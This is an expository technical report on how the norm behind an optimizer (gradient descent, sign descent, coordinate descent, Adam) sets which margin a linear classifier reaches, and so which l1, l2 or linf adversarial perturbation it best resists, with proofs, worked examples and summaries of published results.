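# Optimizer geometry and adversarial robustness: how the norm behind a training algorithm shapes which attacks a model resists

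## Norms, margins and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into a label. Training adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until it labels a set of example images correctly. The optimizer is the rule for making those adjustments. Gradient descent is one optimizer, and practitioners use two others, Adam and Muon, on large networks. A large model can usually fit all of its training examples in many ways, and different optimizers arrive at different ones. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input.

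Optimizers and adversarial attacks are connected through norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a vector. A norm can measure an attacker's change to an image or an optimizer's step through the space of possible weights, and there is more than one sensible choice of norm for each. For the simplest classifiers, the norm built into the optimizer determines which kind of attack the trained classifier resists best, but the link is looser for deep networks.

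### What an attacker may do to an image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe an adversarial example as an input with a small, deliberately worst-case change that leads a model to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Random noise of the same size does far less harm. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, quantified this difference for a linear classifier with randomly oriented weights. If size means Euclidean length and the input has d dimensions, noise must be on the order of √d times larger than the worst-case perturbation to flip the label with a given small probability. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55.

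All of these attacks target a trained classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data; a defence against one may give no protection against the other.

Before asking whether a classifier is robust, one has to fix what the attacker may do. That is the threat model: the set of perturbations δ open to the attacker, here all those of size at most ε in one chosen norm, the attack norm. Three norms cover most of the literature:

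$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

In an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an attacker could turn ten black pixels white or lighten a thousand pixels by 0.01 each. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, so both have size 10. In the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, the first change has size 3.2 and the second 0.32. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any one pixel, so the sizes are 1 and 0.01. An ℓ∞ limit therefore lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an ℓ1 limit allows large changes to a few pixels. Franceschi and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-19, an image-recognition network. The perturbations that fooled it spread over all the pixels as the attack norm approached ℓ∞ and shrank to a few pixels as the norm approached ℓ1.

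The ℓ∞ threat model is motivated by the limited precision of digital images. Many store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Experiments usually allow larger changes, commonly up to 8/255 for small colour photographs. ℓ∞ remains the default threat model in practice, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) concentrates on it for that reason. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) lets the attacker choose from the union of an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ ball.

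None of these balls matches what people see as "the same picture". Most viewers wouldn't notice a photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, but the change can be very large in all three norms. The norms are popular largely because they are exact and allow the following calculation.

### The distance to the boundary

The simplest classifier is linear. It has one weight per pixel, computes the score w·x for an image x, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs with score zero. (Adding a constant offset to the score would change nothing essential.) To move x to the boundary, the attacker needs a perturbation δ with w·δ = −w·x. We want to know how large δ must be.

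Hölder's inequality gives a limit on what any perturbation can achieve:

$$|w\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The ℓq norm is the dual norm of ℓp. Concretely, ‖w‖q is the most that a perturbation of ℓp size 1 can move the score. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Since the attacker needs |w·δ| = |w·x|, the inequality rearranges to ‖δ‖p ≥ |w·x| / ‖w‖q. Some perturbation always attains equality, as a lemma in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) spells out, so this is the exact distance:

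$$\mathrm{dist}_p(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The optimal attack depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, it moves every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that pushes the score towards zero. Under ℓ2, it moves each pixel in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ1, it changes only the pixel with the largest weight.

Two norms are in play here, and confusing them is the easiest mistake to make in this subject. One measures the change to the input. The other measures the weights, and it is the dual of the first. A toy case shows how much depends on it. Let images have 100 pixels. Classifier A has a weight of 1 on a single pixel and 0 on the rest; classifier B has a weight of 0.1 on all of them. Suppose both give some image a score of 1. Leaving aside that real pixels cannot go below black or above white, the distances to the boundary are:

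| | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (one large weight) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (many small weights) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

A and B are equally robust to ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ∞ attacker can fool B with a perturbation one tenth the size needed for A, because tiny changes to each of a hundred pixels add up. An ℓ1 attacker needs a perturbation ten times larger for B than for A, because changing any single pixel has little effect. Resistance to ℓ∞ attacks therefore requires a small ℓ1 norm of the weights, which tends to go with few non-zero weights. Resistance to ℓ1 attacks requires a small ℓ∞ norm, meaning that no single weight is large.

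Real linear models can be highly vulnerable in the same way as B. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the error rose to 99%. Such a shift moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is a sum over all the pixels. For weights of a given typical size, this sum grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at 0.25.

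For a fixed linear classifier, though, the attack norm hardly matters. *How to compare adversarial robustness* proves that changing the ℓp norm only stretches the horizontal axis of the curve of error against perturbation size. The norm matters when comparing different classifiers, such as A and B, and changing the optimizer can produce a different classifier.

No such exact formula exists for a neural network. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, approximate the distance by treating the network as linear near x and dividing the gap between two class scores by the dual norm of that gap's gradient with respect to the input. The dual norm now applies to an input gradient, which depends on the network's weights only indirectly.

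### Many classifiers fit the same data

Each training image xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1. The data are linearly separable if some linear classifier w gets every training example right, meaning yᵢ w·xᵢ > 0 for every i. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) note in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that this condition is easy to satisfy when the input has at least as many dimensions as there are examples.

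If w separates the data, so does any vector close enough to it. When dimensions outnumber examples, there are also directions v with v·xᵢ = 0 for every training image, so adding any multiple of v to w leaves all the training scores unchanged. But it changes ‖w‖q, which changes the distance from each image to the boundary. Classifiers with identical training scores can therefore differ a great deal in robustness.

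The training loss does not determine which separating direction the weights take. Let z = y w·x be the score for the correct class. The two standard losses in this theory, the exponential loss exp(−z) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)), both approach zero as z grows but never reach it. Once w separates the data, doubling w doubles every z and lowers the loss, so no w minimizes it. The weights grow without limit, but their direction, w/‖w‖, can converge. The loss approaches zero along every separating direction as the weights grow.

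Something else has to select the direction, and that is the optimizer. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, use the term implicit bias for this: among the many solutions that minimize the training objective, a particular algorithm tends towards a special one, although nothing in the objective asks for it. The solution in question is often one with a large margin. The margin of a linear classifier is its smallest correct-class score on the training set, divided by a norm of the weights,

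$$\min_i\;\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|},$$

and steepest descent, the family to which gradient descent belongs, tends towards the largest margin in the norm that defines its steps. By the distance formula, a margin with ‖w‖q in the denominator is the ℓp distance from the boundary to the nearest training image, provided the classifier gets them all right.

### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

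Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) defines a classifier as robust at x with radius r if it gives the same label to every point within distance r of x. Robustness alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label to every point within distance ε of the image. It can never exceed standard accuracy. Researchers estimate it by running an attack on each image, and the estimate is too high whenever the attack misses a perturbation that would have worked.

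The usual way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation of each example for the current parameters θ, and the outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the loss on those perturbed examples. The inner problem has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then projects back into the allowed ball. Against the strongest ℓ∞ attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

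Finding the worst perturbation for a linear classifier requires no search. It lowers z by exactly ε‖w‖q, so adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training on the reduced score z − ε‖w‖q. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ case, where the reduction is ε‖w‖₁. They pointed out that this differs from adding an ℓ1 penalty to the loss, because adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the score inside the loss, so the term's effect can fade once the classifier is confident enough.

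Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every update requires computing an attack. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) add that the maximum perturbation size, ε, has to be chosen. At ε = 0, the method is ordinary training. At a very large ε, it yields a classifier that predicts the most frequent label for every input. Between those extremes, gains in robust accuracy usually come with lower standard accuracy.

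### Two meanings of "ℓ∞ margin"

Researchers who study optimizers name a margin after the norm of the weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a slightly idealized form of Adam reaches the maximum "ℓ∞-margin" on separable data, meaning the largest value of min yᵢ w·xᵢ among weight vectors with ‖w‖∞ ≤ 1. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) follows the same convention. Elsayed and colleagues, writing about robustness, instead define the margin as a distance in input space, so their ℓ∞ margin is the smallest ℓ∞ change that reaches the boundary. For a linear classifier, this distance has ‖w‖₁ in the denominator. Classifiers A and B rank in opposite orders under the two definitions.

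In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) use a third convention. They knowingly depart from the optimizer convention and name each margin after the dual norm, so the "ℓ∞-margin" of Zhang and colleagues becomes an "ℓ1 margin". Faghri and colleagues correctly use the dual norm when they state the equivalence between margin and robustness, but in the next sentence they mistakenly omit the mark for the dual and describe the margin as a division by ‖w‖.

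Here "margin" always appears with the weight norm that divides it, as in "the margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm", and "distance" refers to distance between inputs. By the distance formula, a large margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm is a large ℓ1 distance, so it protects against ℓ1 attacks. Without the words "weight norm", someone who reads that Adam maximizes the ℓ∞ margin may well expect protection against ℓ∞ attacks.

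This connection could also be used deliberately. If the likely attack norm is known in advance, one could pick a matched optimizer, meaning one whose weight norm is the dual of the attack norm, and gain some robustness, perhaps without adversarial training. It is less clear whether this is worthwhile, since the margin concerns only the training images. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, find that a mismatch between optimizer and threat model can badly hurt robust accuracy on new inputs, but also that the dual norm is not always the best one to keep small. The best choice depends on the data, and on some data a classifier chosen for its resistance to one attack may be less accurate on unperturbed images.

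## How steepest descent chooses a margin, and which attack that margin resists

The gradient g of the training loss holds one slope per weight, and changing the weights by a small vector v changes the loss by about g·v. An optimizer should make g·v as negative as possible, but doubling v doubles the drop, so it needs a limit on the size of v. Measuring that size requires a norm, and different norms turn the same gradient into different steps.

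### One gradient, three steps

Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ moves the weights a distance η in the direction

$$v=\arg\min_{\|u\|=1}\; g\cdot u .$$

Steepest descent solves the attacker's problem from the previous section, with weights in place of pixels. The fastest rate at which a unit step can lower the loss is therefore ‖g‖\*, the dual norm of the gradient.

Under ℓ2, the best unit step points directly against the gradient, which gives gradient descent. Under ℓ∞, each weight can move by up to 1 independently of the others, so each moves the full amount against its own slope. This gives sign descent, which is closely related to Adam. Under ℓ1, all the weights share a total movement of 1. Moving weight j lowers the loss by |gⱼ| per unit, so all the movement goes to the weight with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent. (If several weights tie, any split between them is equally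 good.) In the table, eⱼ is the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere.

| Norm on the step | Optimizer | Unit step | Unit step when g = (−3, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2 | gradient descent | −g/‖g‖₂ | (0.95, 0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | sign descent | −sign(g) | (1, 1) |
| ℓ1 | coordinate descent | −sign(gⱼ) eⱼ | (1, 0) |

These steps are normalized, meaning their length is η however steep the loss is. Gunasekar and colleagues use an unnormalized version, in which the step minimizes g·v + ½‖v‖². Among vectors of length s, the minimum of this expression is −s‖g‖\* + s²/2, which is lowest at s = ‖g‖\*. The direction is therefore the same as before, but the length is now proportional to the dual norm of the gradient, so the steps shrink as training flattens the loss. Ordinary gradient descent, with the step −ηg, is unnormalized. Sign descent is usually normalized, and its unnormalized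 version multiplies the signs by ‖g‖₁. Normalization doesn't affect which margin the optimizer approaches, but it greatly affects how quickly the optimizer gets there.

### The margin theorem

Gunasekar and colleagues proved their theorem for any norm and any starting weights. It requires linearly separable data and the exponential loss, summed over the training examples. The step multiplier η must stay below some fixed ceiling and also below 1/(B²L), where L is the current loss and B is the largest dual norm of any training image. (The published statement requires only the looser of these two limits, but the proof uses both.) Under these conditions,

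$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\;\min_i\frac{y_i\,w_t\cdot x_i}{\|w_t\|}\;=\;\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,w\cdot x_i .$$

The left side is the margin of the weights after t steps. The right side, γ, is the best margin that any linear classifier can have in the same weight norm. If only one direction attains γ, w/‖w‖ converges to it. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, several directions can tie because the unit balls have flat faces. In that case, the theorem determines the size of the margin but not the direction.

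An algorithm that lowers a sum of losses ends up maximizing the smallest score because the exponential loss gives more and more influence to the worst-fitting examples as the model's weights grow. Suppose two examples have scores of 5 and 10. The first counts e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much in the gradient as the second. Doubling all the model's weights raises the scores to 10 and 20, and the ratio becomes e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Late in training, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the smallest scores.

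The proof is short enough to follow in full. Write rᵢ = exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) for the loss on example i, so that L is the sum of the rᵢ and the negative gradient is the sum of rᵢyᵢxᵢ. Let u be a unit vector that attains the best margin, so yᵢ u·xᵢ ≥ γ for every i. A small step along u lowers the loss at the rate

$$-g\cdot u=\sum_i r_i\,y_i\,u\cdot x_i\;\ge\;\gamma\sum_i r_i=\gamma L .$$

Steepest descent takes the unit direction in which the loss drops fastest, so its rate of decrease, ‖g‖\*, is at least γL as well. Dividing by L shows that a step of length η lowers log L by at least ηγ, less a correction of at most η²B²/2 for the curvature of the loss. By the triangle inequality, the step raises ‖w‖ by at most η.

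Now add up many steps with a total length of T. The log-loss has fallen by at least γT minus the sum C of the curvature corrections, and the weight norm has grown by at most T. No single example's loss can exceed the total, so the smallest score is at least −log L. Writing w₀ and L₀ for the starting weights and loss,

$$\frac{\min_i y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma T-\log L_0-C}{T+\|w_0\|}$$

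once the numerator is positive. As T grows, the starting weights and starting loss become negligible, and the right-hand side tends to γ if C stays small compared with T. The margin cannot exceed γ, because γ is the maximum.

Step size enters the bound only through C. With the theorem's shrinking steps, C stays finite while T goes to infinity. With normalized steps of constant length η, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound levels off at γ − ηB²/2. Sign descent with a small constant step is therefore guaranteed to come close to the best margin, and reducing the step size over time closes the remaining gap.

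The argument depends on the gradient being at least a fixed multiple of the loss, which is special to losses with an exponential tail. Gunasekar and colleagues tested the squared loss, which some finite set of weights can bring exactly to zero, by fitting two points in three dimensions with steepest descent in the ℓ4/3 norm. The solution depended on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps it was not the one with the smallest ℓ4/3 norm. Gradient descent under the squared loss does end at the exact fit closest to its starting point in ℓ2. For most other norms, though, the choice of optimizer no longer determines a known margin.

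### Boosting, and the speed of convergence

The ℓ1 case of the theorem is the oldest and comes from boosting, a method that builds an accurate classifier as a weighted vote of many crude ones. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, adjusts the weight of one crude classifier in each round. This is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with the crude classifiers' outputs taking the place of pixels. Researchers cared about the resulting margin, measured using the ℓ1 norm of the weights, because it seemed to explain why boosted classifiers did well on new data.

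But AdaBoost does not always reach the best margin. In 2004, Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire constructed a dataset on which it converges to a smaller one, because it takes the full step each time. Telgarsky (2013), in *Margins, Shrinkage, and Boosting*, proved that multiplying every step by a small constant ν brings the margin close to the maximum. Practitioners of boosting already did this, under the name "shrinkage", because it worked. The proof also covers the logistic loss, which is almost identical to the exponential loss once scores are large, but not the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). The hinge loss reaches exactly zero at a finite score, so training can stop at any classifier with zero loss, including one with a poor margin.

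Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) later showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on almost all separable datasets, the direction of the weights under gradient descent converges to the classifier with the largest margin in the ℓ2 weight norm. This classifier is the hard-margin support vector machine, which people had computed for decades by solving an explicit optimization problem. Gunasekar and colleagues then extended Telgarsky's strategy from ℓ1 to every norm.

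All of these results describe a limit, so it matters how long the limit takes to arrive. For one of the step rules that Telgarsky analysed, with m training examples, inputs between −1 and 1, the exponential loss and weights that start at zero, the margin after t steps is at least

$$\gamma\Big(1-\frac{\nu}{2}\Big)-\frac{\ln m}{t\,\nu\,\gamma}$$

once t is large enough. With 1,000 examples, a best margin of 0.1 and ν = 0.1, this guarantees 90% of the best margin after about 138,000 steps. The bound is a worst case, and actual training may be faster.

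Telgarsky's steps are effectively the gradient divided by the current loss, so they do not shrink as the loss falls. Gradient descent with a fixed multiplier is much slower. Its loss falls roughly as 1/t and its steps shrink with it, so the total length T grows only as log t. By the inequality above, the guaranteed gap to the best margin shrinks as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. A classifier can fit every training example with near-zero loss and still be far from the margin the theorem guarantees.

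### From the weight norm to the attack norm

Faghri and colleagues connected the theorem, which concerns weights, to attacks, which change inputs. They call a classifier maximally robust in an attack norm if it labels every training image correctly under all perturbations up to the largest possible size ε. By the distance formula, the maximally robust linear classifier is the one with the largest margin in the dual weight norm. They credit this result to a 2009 textbook on robust optimization by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski.

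Steepest descent in a norm maximizes the margin defined by that norm on the weights, so it approaches the classifier most robust to attacks in the dual norm. Sign descent is steepest descent in ℓ∞, so it approaches the classifier most robust to ℓ1 attacks. Coordinate descent, which is steepest descent in ℓ1, does the same for ℓ∞ attacks, and gradient descent does so for ℓ2 attacks because ℓ2 is its own dual.

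Sign descent keeps the wrong norm small for resisting ℓ∞ attacks, even though it moves the weights just as the standard ℓ∞ attack moves the pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker exploits the sum of the absolute weights. A sign descent step of length η raises the largest absolute weight by at most η, but it can raise the sum by η for every weight in the model. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, that is up to 3,072η. Coordinate descent raises the sum by at most η per step.

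The most popular threat model is therefore paired with coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. That is workable in boosting but impractical for a network with millions of weights. In his doctoral thesis, *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) remarks that training mechanisms of this kind produce maximal robustness to perturbations that researchers do not usually consider in adversarial attacks.

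Many linear classifiers add a constant offset to the score, which neither the theorem nor the corollary covers directly. Faghri and colleagues suggest either subtracting the mean from the data or appending a constant 1 to every input, so that the offset becomes one more weight. The second option slightly alters the guarantee because the offset then counts towards the weight norm, as if the attacker could change the appended constant too.

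### A worked example with two points

Suppose the training set has two points, x = (3, 1) with label +1 and −x = (−3, −1) with label −1. Both are classified correctly when 3w₁ + w₂ > 0. The loss is 2 exp(−w·x), and its gradient always points along −(3, 1). If the weights start at zero, the table of steps gives each optimizer's path. Gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1), sign descent raises both equally, and coordinate descent raises only the first. Other starting weights eventually lead to the same directions.

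To compare the three classifiers, we can rescale each so that its score at x is 1, which does not move the boundary. The weights become (1/3, 0) for coordinate descent, (0.3, 0.1) for gradient descent and (1/4, 1/4) for sign descent. The distance from either point to the boundary is then 1 divided by the dual norm of the weights:

| | Weights | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
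| Coordinate descent | (1/3, 0) | **3** | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient descent | (0.3, 0.1) | 2.5 | **3.16** | 3.33 |
| Sign descent | (1/4, 1/4) | 2 | 2.83 | **4** |

Each optimizer has the largest distance in the column that the corollary assigns to it. The sign-descent classifier depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, which is 4 at x. An ℓ∞ attacker can bring that sum to zero by lowering both coordinates by 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to both coordinates, so an ℓ1 attacker needs a perturbation of size 4. The coordinate-descent classifier ignores the second coordinate, so any attacker has to lower the first by 3.

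The bold entries, 3, √10 and 4, are the sizes of x in the three norms. No linear classifier without an offset could do better, because an attacker can always subtract x and reach the origin, where every such classifier has a score of zero.

The optimizers differ only modestly here because there are only two dimensions. If x had d coordinates, the ℓ∞ distance would be their largest absolute value for coordinate descent and their average absolute value for sign descent. The average can be almost d times smaller when x has one large coordinate and the rest are near zero. When all the coordinates have the same absolute value, the two distances are equal, and the choice of optimizer makes no difference to ℓ∞ robustness. The benefit of a matched optimizer therefore depends on the data as well as the norm.

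### Tests on synthetic data

Faghri and colleagues tested the corollary on artificial data. They drew points from a 100-dimensional normal distribution and labelled them with a random linear rule, so the data were always separable. The number of training points ranged from 100 down to about three, giving ratios of dimensions to samples between 1 and 32. They trained linear classifiers with coordinate descent, gradient descent and sign descent for 10,000 steps with tuned settings, and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

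They then measured the largest ε at which the classifier still got every attacked training point right. They did this both by running attacks of increasing size, as one would for a neural network, and by calculating the margin directly. For a linear problem this small, they could also compute a reference answer with CVXPY, a standard solver, because finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 is a convex optimization problem.

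For each attack norm, one of the optimizers was maximally robust, and the gap between it and the others grew with the ratio of dimensions to samples. This is expected because with fewer points to fit, more directions separate the data, so the optimizers can reach more widely differing classifiers. One sentence of the paper lists coordinate descent as producing the most robust classifier against ℓ2 attacks. This is almost certainly a slip for gradient descent, which has that role in the corollary and, according to the appendix, converges to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

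Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the solver's answer against ℓ∞ attacks. Faghri and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps, because they found that coordinate descent approaches its limit more slowly than gradient descent. So even in an easy setting with tuned step sizes, coordinate descent does not fully reach its limit in 10,000 steps.

The tests used only three seeds, but the theorem already guarantees the ordering in the limit, so the tests were needed mainly to check whether the ordering appears within a realistic number of steps. It did for Gaussian data in 100 dimensions. The tests measured robustness only around the training points, so they don't show whether the matched optimizer also gives higher robust accuracy on new data.

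### A vanishing penalty reaches the same classifier

Explicit regularization keeps a weight norm small more directly, by adding a penalty λ‖w‖ to the loss. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in 2004 that on separable data, as λ shrinks towards zero, the direction of the weights that minimize the penalized loss tends to that of the classifier with the largest margin in the norm of the penalty. They proved this for ℓp norms, and Faghri and colleagues point out that the proof works for any norm.

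The reason is close to the one for steepest descent. Suppose the penalized solution has norm R. It must have the lowest loss of all weight vectors of norm R, because otherwise switching to a better one would lower the loss without changing the penalty. One competitor is the best-margin direction scaled up to length R. Its scores are all at least γR, so with n training examples its exponential loss is at most n exp(−γR). If the penalized solution has margin m, its smallest score is mR, and its loss is at least exp(−mR). Combining the two gives

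$$m\;\ge\;\gamma-\frac{\ln n}{R}.$$

A smaller penalty allows larger weights, so R goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, and the margin tends to γ. The penalty must stay positive, because at λ = 0 the training objective again does not distinguish among separating directions, and the optimizer's implicit bias determines the direction.

In the synthetic tests, small ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ penalties yielded the most robust classifiers against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, respectively. ℓ1 regularization fell slightly short because numerical errors ruled out very small values of λ. Adversarial training also reached the maximally robust classifier, but only when ε was set to the largest value that any linear classifier could withstand. If that value isn't known, finding it requires training repeatedly with different values of ε. A penalty needs no such search, since any sufficiently small λ will do.

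For a linear model, a penalty or a convex solver can provide anything that the choice of optimizer can, but choosing the optimizer saves some trouble. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms have kinks where the gradient is undefined, so Faghri and colleagues had to use a special algorithm, proximal gradient descent, for the penalized problems. Sign descent needs no penalty and takes no more computation per step than gradient descent, although it may need to run for a long time before its margin is close to the best.

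The equivalence also means that a penalty can cancel the effect of the optimizer. If the penalized loss has a single minimum, every optimizer that reaches it produces the same classifier. Many practitioners add a small ℓ2 penalty to the loss by habit. If they train a linear model with sign descent, they will eventually get a classifier suited to resisting ℓ2 attacks instead of ℓ1 attacks. Comparing optimizers fairly therefore requires reporting which penalties were used and how long training ran.

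## Which margins Adam, AdamW and Muon approach

Practitioners usually train large networks with Adam, its variant AdamW, or Muon rather than plain sign descent. All three average past gradients, which the margin theorem for steepest descent doesn't allow for, but later work has analysed each of them. The results for Adam seem to conflict. In some analyses it maximizes the margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm, and in others it does so in the ℓ2 norm. The difference is due to a tiny constant in Adam's denominator and the number of examples used to compute each gradient.

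### Adam as a smoothed sign descent

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam rescales them to $\hat m_t=m_t/(1-\beta_1^{t+1})$ and $\hat v_t=v_t/(1-\beta_2^{t+1})$, counting steps from t = 0. It then moves each weight by

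$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa}.$$

The stability constant κ prevents division by zero. Most papers call it ε, but this report uses ε for the size of an attack. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, the defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and κ = 10⁻⁸. An average with parameter β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so these defaults average over about 10 gradients and 1,000 squared gradients.

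If β₁ and β₂ are both zero, Adam's averages depend only on the current gradient. The step becomes −ηg/(|g| + κ), which is sign descent when κ is zero. With larger β₁ and β₂, Adam still behaves like sign descent if the gradient hardly changes over the period being averaged, because then m̂ is close to g and √v̂ is close to |g|. The two methods differ most when a gradient keeps changing sign. If one weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, sign descent moves the weight by the full η each time. With β₁ = 0.9, Adam's averaged gradient is only about 0.05 in size while √v̂ stays near 1, so Adam moves the weight by only about 0.05η.

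On separable data the gradients also shrink as the loss falls. Suppose each step multiplies the gradient by a factor r slightly below 1. If r² is less than β₂, the average of squared gradients shrinks more slowly than the current squared gradient, so old gradients dominate the denominator. For β₂ = 0.999, this happens when the gradient shrinks by more than about 0.05% per step. Smaller learning rates slow the shrinking. Zhang and colleagues proved that as the learning rate goes to zero, the errors in both averages become negligible relative to the overall size of the gradient.

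### The stability constant

Wang and colleagues found in 2021 that Adam is biased towards a large margin in the ℓ2 weight norm, as Gronich and Vardi (2026) recount in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They analysed a version of Adam with no averaging in the numerator of its update and a positive constant κ in the denominator. On separable data the gradients tend to zero while κ stays fixed, so κ eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every weight's gradient by nearly the same constant, which amounts to gradient descent with a very large learning rate.

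The example below shows the change for two weights with gradients in a 3 to 1 ratio, κ = 10⁻⁸ and no memory. Steps are in units of η.

| Sizes of the two gradients | Sizes of the two steps | Ratio of the steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3×10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 0.997 and 0.990 | 1.01 |
| 3×10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸ | 0.75 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3×10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.029 and 0.0099 | 2.94 |

Zhang and colleagues set κ to zero, reasoning that people seldom train long enough for it to matter, and obtained the ℓ∞ weight norm. Their theorem covers the exponential and logistic losses on separable data, with gradients computed on the whole training set. It requires β₁ ≤ β₂ and a starting point where every weight has a nonzero gradient. The learning rate must never increase and must tend to zero slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.

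The rate of convergence depends on how quickly the learning rate falls. If it falls as 1/tᵃ with a below 2/3, the gap to the best margin shrinks at least as fast as d/t^(a/2), where d is the number of weights. For a between 2/3 and 1, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(1−a). (The paper's introduction drops a minus sign here, but its corollary has the correct exponent.) At a = 1, the guarantee is only 1/log t. Ordinary gradient descent has a similarly slow guarantee for its own margin, so Adam's guarantee is much better when its learning rate falls more slowly than 1/t.

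The theory was tested on 50 random points in 50 dimensions with random labels. This dataset was chosen from ten such sets because the best ℓ2 and ℓ∞ directions differed most on it, and training ran for a million steps. Adam approached the best margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm whether its stability constant κ was 0 or 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent approached the best margin in the ℓ2 weight norm. One hand-picked dataset is weak evidence for how far apart the optimizers usually end up, but it shows that Adam with κ > 0 can still favor the ℓ∞ margin after a million steps, despite its eventual ℓ2 limit.

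*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) explains how both results can hold in the same training run. While the gradients are large compared with κ, Adam behaves like sign descent and builds up weights with nearly the best ℓ∞ margin. The gradients become comparable to κ only when the smallest score is about ln(1/κ), so by then the largest weight is about ln(1/κ)/γ, where γ is the best margin in the ℓ∞ weight norm. Adam's steps then follow the gradient, but turning the weight vector requires moving it a distance comparable to its current length. Because the gradients keep shrinking, the distance covered grows only as the logarithm of the summed learning rates.

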